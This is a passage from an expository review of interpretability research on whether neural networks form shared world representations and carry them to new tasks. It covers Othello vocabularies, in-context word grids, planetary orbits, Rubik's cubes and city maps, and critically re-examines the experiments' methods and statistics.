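*mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) tested this by writing Othello games in several vocabularies. In the simplest kind, each move has its own token, so two vocabularies of this kind differ only in their token names. "Split" vocabularies spell each move with one to three tokens, and "compositional" ones give the column and then the row. Every move has exactly one translation and the rules never change, so the versions are exact isomorphs.

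Hua and colleagues trained networks of the same design as Othello-GPT on 20 million games, choosing a vocabulary at random for each game. No game mixed vocabularies, and the training data never paired a game with its translation. In some runs, however, a few moves had the same token in both vocabularies. They call these shared tokens anchor tokens.

They then trained a probe on games in one vocabulary and applied it, unchanged, to games in the other. The table shows the share of squares it read correctly, averaged over three runs:

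| Pair of vocabularies | No shared tokens | 1 shared | 2 shared | 4 shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple and simple | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Simple and split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Simple and compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.97 is about as high as a probe reaches on its own vocabulary. A score of 0.53 is no evidence of a common code, because Nanda and colleagues got 0.62 by always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game, without looking at the moves. The average of 0.82 doesn't necessarily mean that every run was partially aligned, since two runs at 0.97 and one at 0.53 would give the same result.

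Two shared tokens were enough for a network to use the same board representation for two simple vocabularies. Two vocabularies can also come to share a representation through a third. In a network trained on three vocabularies, the second and third each shared four tokens with the first but none with each other, and a probe transferred between the second and third still scored 0.97.

When 20 vocabularies shared no tokens, they fell into groups, and probes carried over well within a group but badly between groups. One possible reason is that Othello is unchanged by a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either diagonal, so there are four equally good ways to match the squares of two vocabularies. If a network matched each square to its mirror image, the two vocabularies would share the structure completely, but a probe carried from one to the other would score badly. One shared token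 for a square off the diagonals would rule out the three rotated or reflected matchings. Hua and colleagues did not allow for rotated or reflected boards when scoring the probes, so the low scores may understate how much structure the vocabularies shared.

Some probes, when applied to a split or compositional vocabulary, recovered a nearly perfect board with black and white swapped throughout. Hua and colleagues counted this as alignment, taking the better of the plain and swapped scores, because the swapped board contains the same information. This is reasonable for the same reason that any of the six matchings between pegs and balloon sizes would be acceptable. Work by Nanda and colleagues suggests how the swap could arise. If the network represents ownership the same way in both vocabularies but reverses the code for whose turn it is, a probe for color will assign every disc the wrong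 color.

Interventions showed that the aligned networks also use the common board. Hua and colleagues changed a square with a probe trained on the same vocabulary as the game, or with one trained on the other vocabulary, and counted errors as Li and colleagues had:

| Network | Probe from the same vocabulary | Probe from the other vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not aligned | 0.28 | 2.75 |
| Aligned | 0.19 | 0.20 |

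Leaving the hidden state unchanged gives 2.68 errors, so a probe from the other vocabulary was useless in the unaligned network. That network evidently had a separate working board for each vocabulary. In the aligned network, either probe could change the board for either vocabulary. This is much stronger evidence than the small effects in QwQ-32B that a network uses a shared code.

### One board or two of the same shape

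Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a network on ordinary Othello and on "Iago", which is Othello with its 64 tokens shuffled, so that each token generally names different squares in the two games. The network's representations of the board had the same arrangement in both games but lay in different directions of the hidden state. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical, which is no higher than chance. After the best-fitting rotation the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted in the same way.

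They also fitted a single rotation to the hidden states from one set of paired games and tested it on new ones. When they applied it partway through an ordinary game, the network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the last.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learned a structure that doesn't depend on the tokens, but two separate boards would explain the result equally well. Because the games differ only in their labels, a network that learned each one independently might well arrive at the same arrangement twice. Even networks of different designs can develop similar hidden states. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven kinds of language model on Othello and compared several pairs. After a linear mapping, the similarity of their hidden states ranged from 0.69 to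 0.97. Some of that similarity must come from something other than an accurate board, because the networks compared on random games had trained on only 20,000 of them and still chose illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time.

Chawla and colleagues trained another network whose results make the separation look more likely. It learned ordinary Othello together with a variant that uses the same tokens but flips only the outermost two trapped discs. The two games are not isomorphic, but in the early and late layers their probe directions had a similarity of about 0.95 before any rotation. In these networks, then, games with the same tokens had nearly the same board directions even though their rules differed. The directions were unrelated when the games had the same rules but different tokens. A rotation that researchers compute from paired games also doesn't help the network unless the network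 can apply an equivalent itself. Chawla and colleagues didn't test whether further training on one game improved the other.

### Aligned boards without transfer

Hua and colleagues did test this, and limited what the networks learned at first to leave room for improvement:

1. They trained networks on 460,000 games that all began with the same three moves, translated into the different vocabularies. This left the networks weaker on games with other openings.
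2. They fine-tuned each network on 102,000 games with any opening, but in only one of its vocabularies.
3. They checked repeatedly during fine-tuning how often the network's top choice was legal in each vocabulary.

If the network uses the same internal board for both vocabularies, what it learns about new openings in the first should also help in the second. With no shared tokens, the two internal boards didn't align and accuracy in the second vocabulary didn't improve, as expected. With eight shared tokens, the boards aligned well, but accuracy in the second vocabulary fell while accuracy in the first improved.

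In a third design, the network read games in either vocabulary but always answered in a common output vocabulary. The internal boards aligned again, with a cross-vocabulary probe score of about 0.9 for two simple vocabularies. This time, fine-tuning on games in the first vocabulary improved predictions for games in the second as much as for games in the first. The gain in the second vocabulary was slightly weaker with split or compositional vocabularies and clearest early in fine-tuning. The same pattern held in networks trained on four vocabularies.

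### Why the answer is the likely obstacle

The network with eight shared tokens could encode a game from either vocabulary on a common board, and the interventions show that aligned networks use such a board to choose moves. The network must then express the chosen move in the right vocabulary, and it has separate output weights for each token. During fine-tuning in the first vocabulary, tokens that belong only to the second are never the right answer, so training lowers their scores. The network may then choose a legal square but output the wrong vocabulary's token for it, which would explain why accuracy in the second vocabulary fell. Phillips's 1998 analysis of one-way networks pointed to the same weakness.

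Low accuracy in the second vocabulary could mean that the network learned nothing useful for it, or that the network knows legal moves but gives them in the first vocabulary. A simple check would be to ignore the first vocabulary's tokens and see whether the highest-scoring token of the second is a legal move. If it is, the knowledge transferred and only the choice of vocabulary was wrong.

Training with a common output vocabulary also encourages the network to share the computations that determine which moves are legal. Hua and colleagues measured alignment at layer 6 of 8, so a network with two output vocabularies could still have separate computations for this after that layer. Part of the failure could therefore lie in working out legal moves from the board. A common output vocabulary doesn't, however, teach the network to express moves in the second vocabulary, because the network never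 has to do so.

These networks are tiny compared with today's language models, and each vocabulary has fewer than 180 tokens. Their training data contained no dictionary or explanation relating two vocabularies, whereas a user can tell a language model in the prompt that "attack" means "pick up". Unlike these networks, a reasoning model can also work out its answer in familiar words and then translate it. The experiment shows that a shared representation does not guarantee transfer, but it does not measure how often large models fail in this way.

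## Word grids learned from a prompt

A language model can pick up a new structure from a single prompt, with no further training, whereas Othello-GPT needed a huge number of games to form its internal board. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a hidden 4-by-4 grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving one word up, down, left or right at each step, and listed the words they reached. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, was given this list and had to predict the next word. Any neighbor of the last word counted as correct. The grid isn't mentioned in the list, and the model can't have memorized it because the arrangement is random.

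As the list grew, the hidden states came to reflect the grid. Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden state over its recent mentions and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough words, the plot looked like a slightly warped 4-by-4 grid.

In another experiment, the researchers arranged the days of the week around a ring in scrambled order. The two strongest directions in the model's hidden states still showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the next two showed the scrambled ring. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted well on the scrambled ring. A word's usual meaning can therefore remain in the hidden state alongside its new role.

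### Two ways to measure the match

The Dirichlet energy is low when neighboring words have similar hidden states. Let hᵢ be the average hidden state of word i, and let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 if they are not. The energy is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

summed over all pairs of words. A network could reach zero by giving every word the same hidden state, and shrinking all the distances also lowers the energy. Researchers therefore often divide it by the same sum taken over all pairs, neighbors or not. Distance correlation, as used in this work, is the correlation between how far apart two words' hidden states are and how many steps separate the words on the grid.

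Suppose three words lie on a line in the order apple, sand, math, and each hidden state is a single number. Counting each pair once gives:

| Apple, sand, math | Energy | Energy divided by total | Distance correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 5 | 0.83 | −0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

In the first row, the two neighboring pairs contribute 1 each, and the pair at the ends adds 4 to the total, so the ratio is 2/6. The second row is a scaled-down copy of the first, so only the raw energy changes. The third row puts math between apple and sand, and both adjusted measures get worse.

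### Copying pairs can draw a grid

Park and colleagues found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began rising quickly. They concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. They also considered whether the model was just recalling which words had followed which. For a grid of 25 words, they estimated that after l words, the chance that the current word has appeared before is 1 − (24/25)^l, which is 98 per cent after 100 words. A perfect copier's accuracy would follow this curve. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which rules out perfect copying but not imperfect copying.

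*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi's 2026 post on the ICLR conference's blog track, argues that copying explains both the predictions and the grid. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. Induction heads use this information to find the word that followed the current one earlier in the text, and make the model more likely to predict it. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbors, so a model that copies pairs gives valid answers without a map of the grid.

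Adding information about the preceding word can also produce the grid. Over a long walk, each word's average hidden state becomes roughly its own vector plus the mean of its neighbors' vectors. On the three-word line, let a, s and m be unrelated vectors for apple, sand and math. After mixing, they become

a + s, s + ½(a + m), and m + s.

The first two differ by ½(m − a), and so do the last two. The three words now lie evenly spaced on a straight line in the right order, with the best scores in the table above, although no step computed their positions. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors and the 4-by-4 grid, and one round of mixing was enough to make the grid visible.

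Arditi also switched off some of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Switching off 32 random heads lowered accuracy only to about 0.85. Without its induction heads, the model still had the grid but lost more than half its accuracy, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions. The grid may still contribute, because Park and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that changing the hidden states along its main directions affected the predictions. Arditi's explanation is also incomplete, because the previous-token heads work from the start of the walk but the grid becomes clear only much later.

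Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies pairs and infers the larger structure. They computed the average difference between its hidden states on grid walks and on ring walks. Adding this difference to the hidden states on new ring walks moved the predictions 45 per cent of the way toward those for a grid, while adding random vectors had almost no effect. They also replaced whole hidden states in a ring walk with ones from a grid walk. This made the model favor pairs of grid neighbors that had never appeared together in the ring walk, which they take as evidence against pure copying. But the model had read the grid walk when it produced those hidden states, so they might contain predictions it had already made by copying pairs from that walk.

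### Asking for the next word a little later

A model could predict neighboring words using either a map of the grid or a list of pairs, so success at this task doesn't show which it has learned. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues therefore tested whether models can use the grid's structure for other tasks. They call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert otherwise, so the label can change from one question to another. A representation is flexibly deployable if it is also deployable in contexts other than the one that produced it.

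They tested OLMo 2 13B (2024) and three sizes of Gemma 3 (2025) on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and several formatting tokens separated its last word from the answer. Over 1,000 word arrangements, the models reliably gave a valid next word in the first condition but struggled in the second. Both measures showed the structure about equally well in the two conditions, and if anything slightly better in the second. Lengthening the context to 1,500 didn't help.

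Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. Arditi's account suggests that the drop could come from disrupted copying. An induction head looks up what followed the current token earlier in the prompt. When the model continues the walk directly, the current token is the last word of the walk. When formatting tokens come in between, the model first has to find that word again. If this extra step disrupts copying, the grid may have been inert in both conditions.

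### Two steps down

In the second task, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, the walk is followed by examples that pair a word with the word two steps below it on the grid, and the model must complete a new pair. Copying pairs from the walk doesn't work, because these words are never next to each other in it, but a solver can work out the answer by counting shared neighbors. Two words two steps apart in a straight line have exactly one neighbor in common, while two words that touch diagonally have two. The examples then show which direction is "down".

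On the 4-by-4 grid, the open models scored about 40 per cent with both this rule and a one-step rule, only slightly better than guessing. For the one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbor of the given word. Lepori and colleagues calculate that guessing any neighbor seen in the walk would be right 33.3 per cent of the time on this grid, 31.2 per cent on the 5-by-5 grid, and a little over half the time on lines.

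The two-step rule has a different shortcut, as Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) show in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. On the 4-by-4 grid, the rule divides the 16 words into eight separate pairs, and the prompt gives six of them as examples. The examples and the word in the question account for 13 words, so a random choice among the other three is right a third of the time. A score of 40 per cent is therefore little evidence that a model used the grid.

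A solver could do much better on the one-step rule by combining the two shortcuts and choosing a neighbor that no example has given as an answer. With ten examples chosen at random from the twelve possible pairs, this method would be right about 59 per cent of the time on the 4-by-4 grid. The models had all the necessary pairs in the prompt and still scored about 40 per cent, so using the grid in their hidden states was not their only difficulty.

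When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of the open models scored above 75 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid with both rules, so they could often infer and apply the rule once the structure was written out. Written coordinates may also make the task easier by letting the model add two to a number instead of navigating a grid.

### Reasoning models on lines and grids

Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some had partial success on lines with one-step and two-step rules, but accuracy collapsed on grids. A line is easier to reconstruct in writing because a solver can join the pairs end to end, while each word on a grid has to fit with its neighbors in two directions.

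Both Gemini models had near-perfect scores when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they could infer the rule and apply it. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the grading was lenient because a description could pass without putting any word in its correct place. In a separate test, the researchers told the reasoning models the grid's size and that the examples linked positions on it. Accuracy improved but remained imperfect.

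Reducing or removing the written reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning budget could not be set below 128 tokens, often did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no written reasoning, sometimes did much better, especially at predicting the next word on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash had to rely on its hidden states instead of faulty written reasoning. If so, Flash can sometimes use the structure in its hidden states. However, copying pairs is enough to predict the next word on a line, so Flash may have improved without using a map.

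### Whether the models connect the examples to the walk

Of the four steps of transfer, the models could be failing at encoding the grid or at operating on it. If they treat the examples as questions about the grid, they may encode and hold it but be unable to operate on it. But the standard prompt doesn't say that the examples are about the grid, and a model might read a pair such as "lime" and "fig" as part of an unrelated word puzzle. The failure would then be one of encoding, because the model never relates the question to the structure.

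The hidden states partly support this explanation. Lepori and colleagues compared the Dirichlet energy of the same words in the walk and in the examples, and found that the words' hidden states reflected the grid less well in the examples. A model that doesn't carry a word's position over to the examples has little information from which to infer the rule. Arditi's account would also predict this loss, since the words in the examples no longer follow their neighbors. A more direct test would be to copy each word's hidden state from the walk into the examples and the question, and see whether accuracy rises.

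Lepori and colleagues tried to make the connection clearer by presenting the task three times in one prompt, with the same 5-by-5 grid, the same words and three examples each time. The models still did poorly. Matsutani and colleagues had more success with up to 32 demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples and answer. The demonstrations used the same grid as the final question but assigned the words to different places, so each was a renamed version of the final problem and the model couldn't copy the demonstrated answers. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families.

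Much of this improvement came from elimination. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which removes the information about which words are neighbors but keeps the words, three small Qwen3 models did almost as well as with the original. They had apparently learned to rule out words that the demonstrations had already used. Newer closed models did clearly better with the original walk than with the shuffled one, so elimination can't explain all of their improvement. One of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, scored above 80 per cent with 32 demonstrations, even with its written reasoning turned off. The failures of the 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do when a prompt shows them how to use the walk.

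### What the demonstrations change inside the model

Matsutani and colleagues could read the grid from the Qwen3 models' hidden states equally well with and without demonstrations. But with demonstrations, the hidden states for the words in the examples reflected the grid more closely, and the models put relatively more attention on the walk when answering. Both changes suggest that the demonstrations helped the models connect the examples to the walk. Demonstrations on differently shaped grids also improved accuracy, so at least part of what carried over was how to approach the task rather than the structure of a particular grid.

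To test whether the models used the grid, Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions of the hidden state that carried it. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, with changes of the same size. They did this for three Qwen3 models and five grid shapes. Averaging over all 15 combinations gives these reductions in the log probability of the correct answer:

| Directions removed | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
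| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random | 0.176 | 0.062 |

Without demonstrations, removing the grid did less harm than removing random directions in 14 of the 15 combinations, as one would expect if the grid had little effect. With 16 demonstrations, the harm from removing the grid rose relative to the harm from removing random directions in all 15, and the change was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations lead the models to use the grid more.

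On average, though, removing the grid did almost the same harm with and without demonstrations. The comparison with random directions changed because removing those did much less harm when the prompt contained demonstrations. Some correction for this is reasonable, since a longer prompt may help a model recover from any damage. But the conclusion that these small models use the grid more with demonstrations depends on random directions being the right control.

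## Orbits and city maps: training a model on a new task about the same world

The word-grid models had to use a new structure without further training. More often, developers take a network that has learned one task and fine-tune it on a small set of examples of another. If the network has learned how the world behind the first task works, a few examples should be enough for it to learn a second task about the same world.

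In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, who had earlier led the study of Manhattan taxi routes, worked with Chang and colleagues to turn this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when many fit the examples. Although it is called a probe, the test examines only what a network outputs after fine-tuning, not its hidden state.

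### How the inductive bias probe works

The simplest case is a line of numbered positions. The network reads a list of moves that starts at position 1, where R means one step right and L one step left. The lists "R" and "R, R, L" both end at position 2, while "R, R" ends at position 3. The test has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 lists, each paired with the label of the position where it ends.
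3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

Because the labels are arbitrary, the test measures which lists the copies treat alike. Let φ(x) be the position where list x ends, and let m(x) be the label that a fine-tuned copy predicts for it. The two scores, for respecting and distinguishing states, are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

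D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

where the probabilities run over pairs of lists and over copies. Suppose four copies give these predictions:

| Copy | "R" (position 2) | "R, R, L" (position 2) | "R, R" (position 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four copies give matching labels to the two lists that end at position 2, so R-IB is 0.75. The list that ends at position 3 gets a different label from the other two lists in five of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.625.

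A copy that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. Even a perfect learner has a D-IB of only about 0.5, because two positions get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores, but they describe the rescaling in two conflicting ways. Under the description that fits their conclusions, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Random guessing can still produce a high D-IB on this scale, so neither score means much alone.

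### Lines and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs, including the transformer, which is the design behind most language models. They trained each to predict legal moves on the line and in Othello, and its top choice was legal at least 99 per cent of the time. The table shows how training on moves changed the scores for a line of five positions and for Othello:

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
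| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

By this measure, training on Othello did not make the transformer more likely to generalize by board position. Yet Othello-GPT, also a transformer, has a readable board in its hidden state and uses it to choose moves. Both findings can be true because a hidden state can contain both the board and the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels does little to favor one over the other. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number of examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB on Othello rose from 0.36 to 0.85, but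 its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. The fine-tuned copies may have been memorizing individual games.

The networks also tended to group boards that have the same legal moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Grouping states this way doesn't produce a homomorphism. On the five-position line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves, but a step left from 2 reaches the end of the line and a step left from 3 doesn't. Knowing only a state's group therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of a move.

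Vafa and colleagues measured transfer more directly with three new questions about the Othello board: which color has more discs, whether black has more in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edge. Earlier training on moves helped every architecture on every question. The transformer's accuracy on the first question rose from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. The networks had carried over something useful, but a comparison with untrained networks can't show that it was a representation of the board.

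They also report that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these questions, but they give the correlations without their signs. Their summary score is R-IB/(1 − D-IB). Calculating it from the published figures for all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives correlations with accuracy of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. These match the reported correlations in size, but the minus signs mean that higher scores went with worse transfer. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose D-IB of 0.99 gives it a summary score of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5. The figures therefore don't show that the probe predicts transfer.

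### Planets and false laws of gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each as a list of positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, it reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

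According to Newton, a planet's future path depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. These make up the state. To apply the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on a different simple function of the state. Since the outputs were now numbers instead of labels, they measured how alike the copies treated two inputs by

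I(x, x′) = −E[ (m(x) − m(x′))² ],

averaged over the copies. They compared this with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On our own solar system, with the true force supplied at 1 per cent of the points, its predictions were poor. An oracle with equally few examples predicted the forces well.

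In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the fine-tuned network's predictions. For the oracle, the search found Newton's law every time. For the network, it found these:

| Sample | Formula that force is proportional to |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
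| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its predictions followed no simple formula, and the search returned whichever formula best fitted each sample. Even so, it is striking that three of the five formulas omit distance.

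The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair because the oracle received the masses, while the network saw only positions, and a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two correct forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The search then gave a force proportional to m₁/e^r, so hidden masses can't be the whole explanation.

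Three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did mostly poorly on a similar test. The prompt gave a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and the models had to estimate the force at the other 440. The prompt didn't label these values as forces, so the models may have failed to connect the question to physics they had learned. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

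### An ellipse or a force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighboring bins are no more related than any other two. In the network that Vafa's team released, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token reached an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network that represents position this poorly can't compute distances reliably, let alone forces.

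In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

With twice as many bins, an equally good map would therefore require about 2.2 times as much data. The formula can't fully explain the planet results, because improvement slowed at larger scales. The original network also predicted orbits almost perfectly, so it must have represented positions in some form, even if a linear probe of its tokens couldn't recover them well.

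Liu and colleagues then changed the training in three ways. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, which gave the network an accurate map from the start. This caused small prediction errors to build up until planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins. Their last change was to limit how many past positions the network could see:

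| Positions visible | R² of probes for force | R² of probes for the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network represented the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did. With two positions it represented the force, as Newton did. Newton's laws explain why two are enough. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

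r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r(t) is the position and a(t) the acceleration due to the force. The two visible positions supply the first two terms, so the force is all the network has left to work out.

The network that represented the ellipse made better long-range predictions, because an error in any single position matters less when there are many positions. Both representations are correct for these orbits, but only representing the force would also let the network predict what happens if, say, a second star passes by. A network's representation of a problem's structure can therefore be excellent for that problem but wrong for the next one.

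Liu and colleagues speculate that a representation of force would help a network generalize to unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. They report no fine-tuning on a new task and no results from the inductive bias probe. Their planetary systems were also simpler than those in the original experiment, because every sun pulled equally hard, so the network never had to infer a mass.

### Learning the cube before solving it

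Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, tested whether a better representation of the state helps with later training. They trained transformers to solve 2×2 and 3×3 Rubik's Cubes. The standard network learned to list the moves of a shortest solution when given only the scrambled cube, not its state after each move. Other networks also learned to predict the color of every square after each move, either before learning to solve the cube, using random moves, or while learning to solve it.

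Probes decoded the cube's state more accurately from the networks that had learned to predict colors. When Gupta and colleagues edited the networks' representations to encode a different state, these networks were also more likely to choose a good move for the new state, so they relied on the representation more.

All the networks then went through reinforcement learning, in which a network attempts each cube several times and training strengthens the attempts that succeed. An attempt counted as correct in the final test if it took at most three moves more than the shortest solution. These are the results for the 3×3 cube:

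| Earlier training | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions only | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| Colors first, then solutions | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| Colors and solutions together | 25.7% | 29.6% |

The networks that had learned colors started higher and gained about twice as much. Extra cubes can't explain this, because the last network trained on the same cubes as the first. But it received much more information about each cube.

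Gupta and colleagues also trained 41 networks of each size with different amounts of color prediction. The more accurately a probe could read the cube, the more a network tended to gain from reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.80 for the 2×2 cube but only 0.35 for the 3×3. These figures rose to 0.94 and 0.84 only when Gupta and colleagues left out the seven networks with the least accurate probes, which they argue behaved atypically. Since the networks differed only in how much they were trained on color prediction, the larger gains may come from more training on cubes in general rather than from a better representation.

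One way to separate them is to train another network on the wrong targets, such as the colors of a different cube. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) used this kind of control for models that act in text environments. Some models learned to predict what they would really observe after an action, and others learned from mismatched observations. Correct observations improved prediction far more than task performance. When the models wrote their actions freely, those trained on correct observations solved the fewest tasks of the three main groups. Some of the benefit of learning to predict a world may therefore come from the additional training.

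### Cities that don't join the map

A network may also have a good map and still fail to add anything to it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city had a random number for a name, and the transformers never saw coordinates. The seven tasks were to give the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction and the perimeter of a shape, and to say whether a city lies inside a shape and whether two lines cross.

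Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities quite differently. Learning angles produced a two-dimensional sheet, while learning distances produced thin threads. A linear probe could read the coordinates from most of them anyway. To compare two networks, Park used a measure called CKA:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

K and L are tables, one for each network, that record how similar each pair of cities is in that network's hidden states, after centering. The measure ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if the hidden states are rotated or uniformly rescaled. Even excluding line crossing, which no network learned alone, it was as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks. Between networks trained on two tasks each, it was always above 0.84, even when they had no task in common. Networks could learn line crossing when they trained on any other task with it, perhaps because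 they learned the map they needed from the other task.

Park then invented 100 new cities in the Atlantic. He took a network trained on all seven tasks, whose hidden states showed a recognizable world map, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions from one task about the new cities, mixed with some old questions. If every task uses the same map, learning a new city's location through one task should help with the other six.

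To compare tasks, Park scored improvement on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (performance as good as on the original cities). For tasks with numerical answers, the scale is logarithmic. If the model's error starts at 1,000 and its error on the original cities is 10, a drop to 100 scores 0.5.

Fine-tuning on angles improved the network's answers about the new cities in all the other tasks, but fine-tuning on distances improved only its answers about distances. The distance questions contained all the information the network needed, since three distances to known cities that aren't in a line are enough to fix a new city's position, and each new city appeared in at least a thousand questions on average.

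The distance task also did harm when combined with other tasks. When Park fine-tuned on two tasks at once, he expected each test result to be at least as good as with the better of the two alone, but combinations that included distance regularly fell short. He also trained a probe on the original cities and used it to locate the new ones. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distance.

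A network that had the new cities in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the Atlantic was not the problem. The harm also occurred in a network with about four times as many parameters. Park suggests that training on distances stores the new cities in parts of the hidden state that the other tasks don't use. He calls such tasks divergent, and suggests looking for them by training a network on one task alone and checking whether it arranges the cities unusually. But distance is his only clear example, and he stresses that the evidence is correlational.

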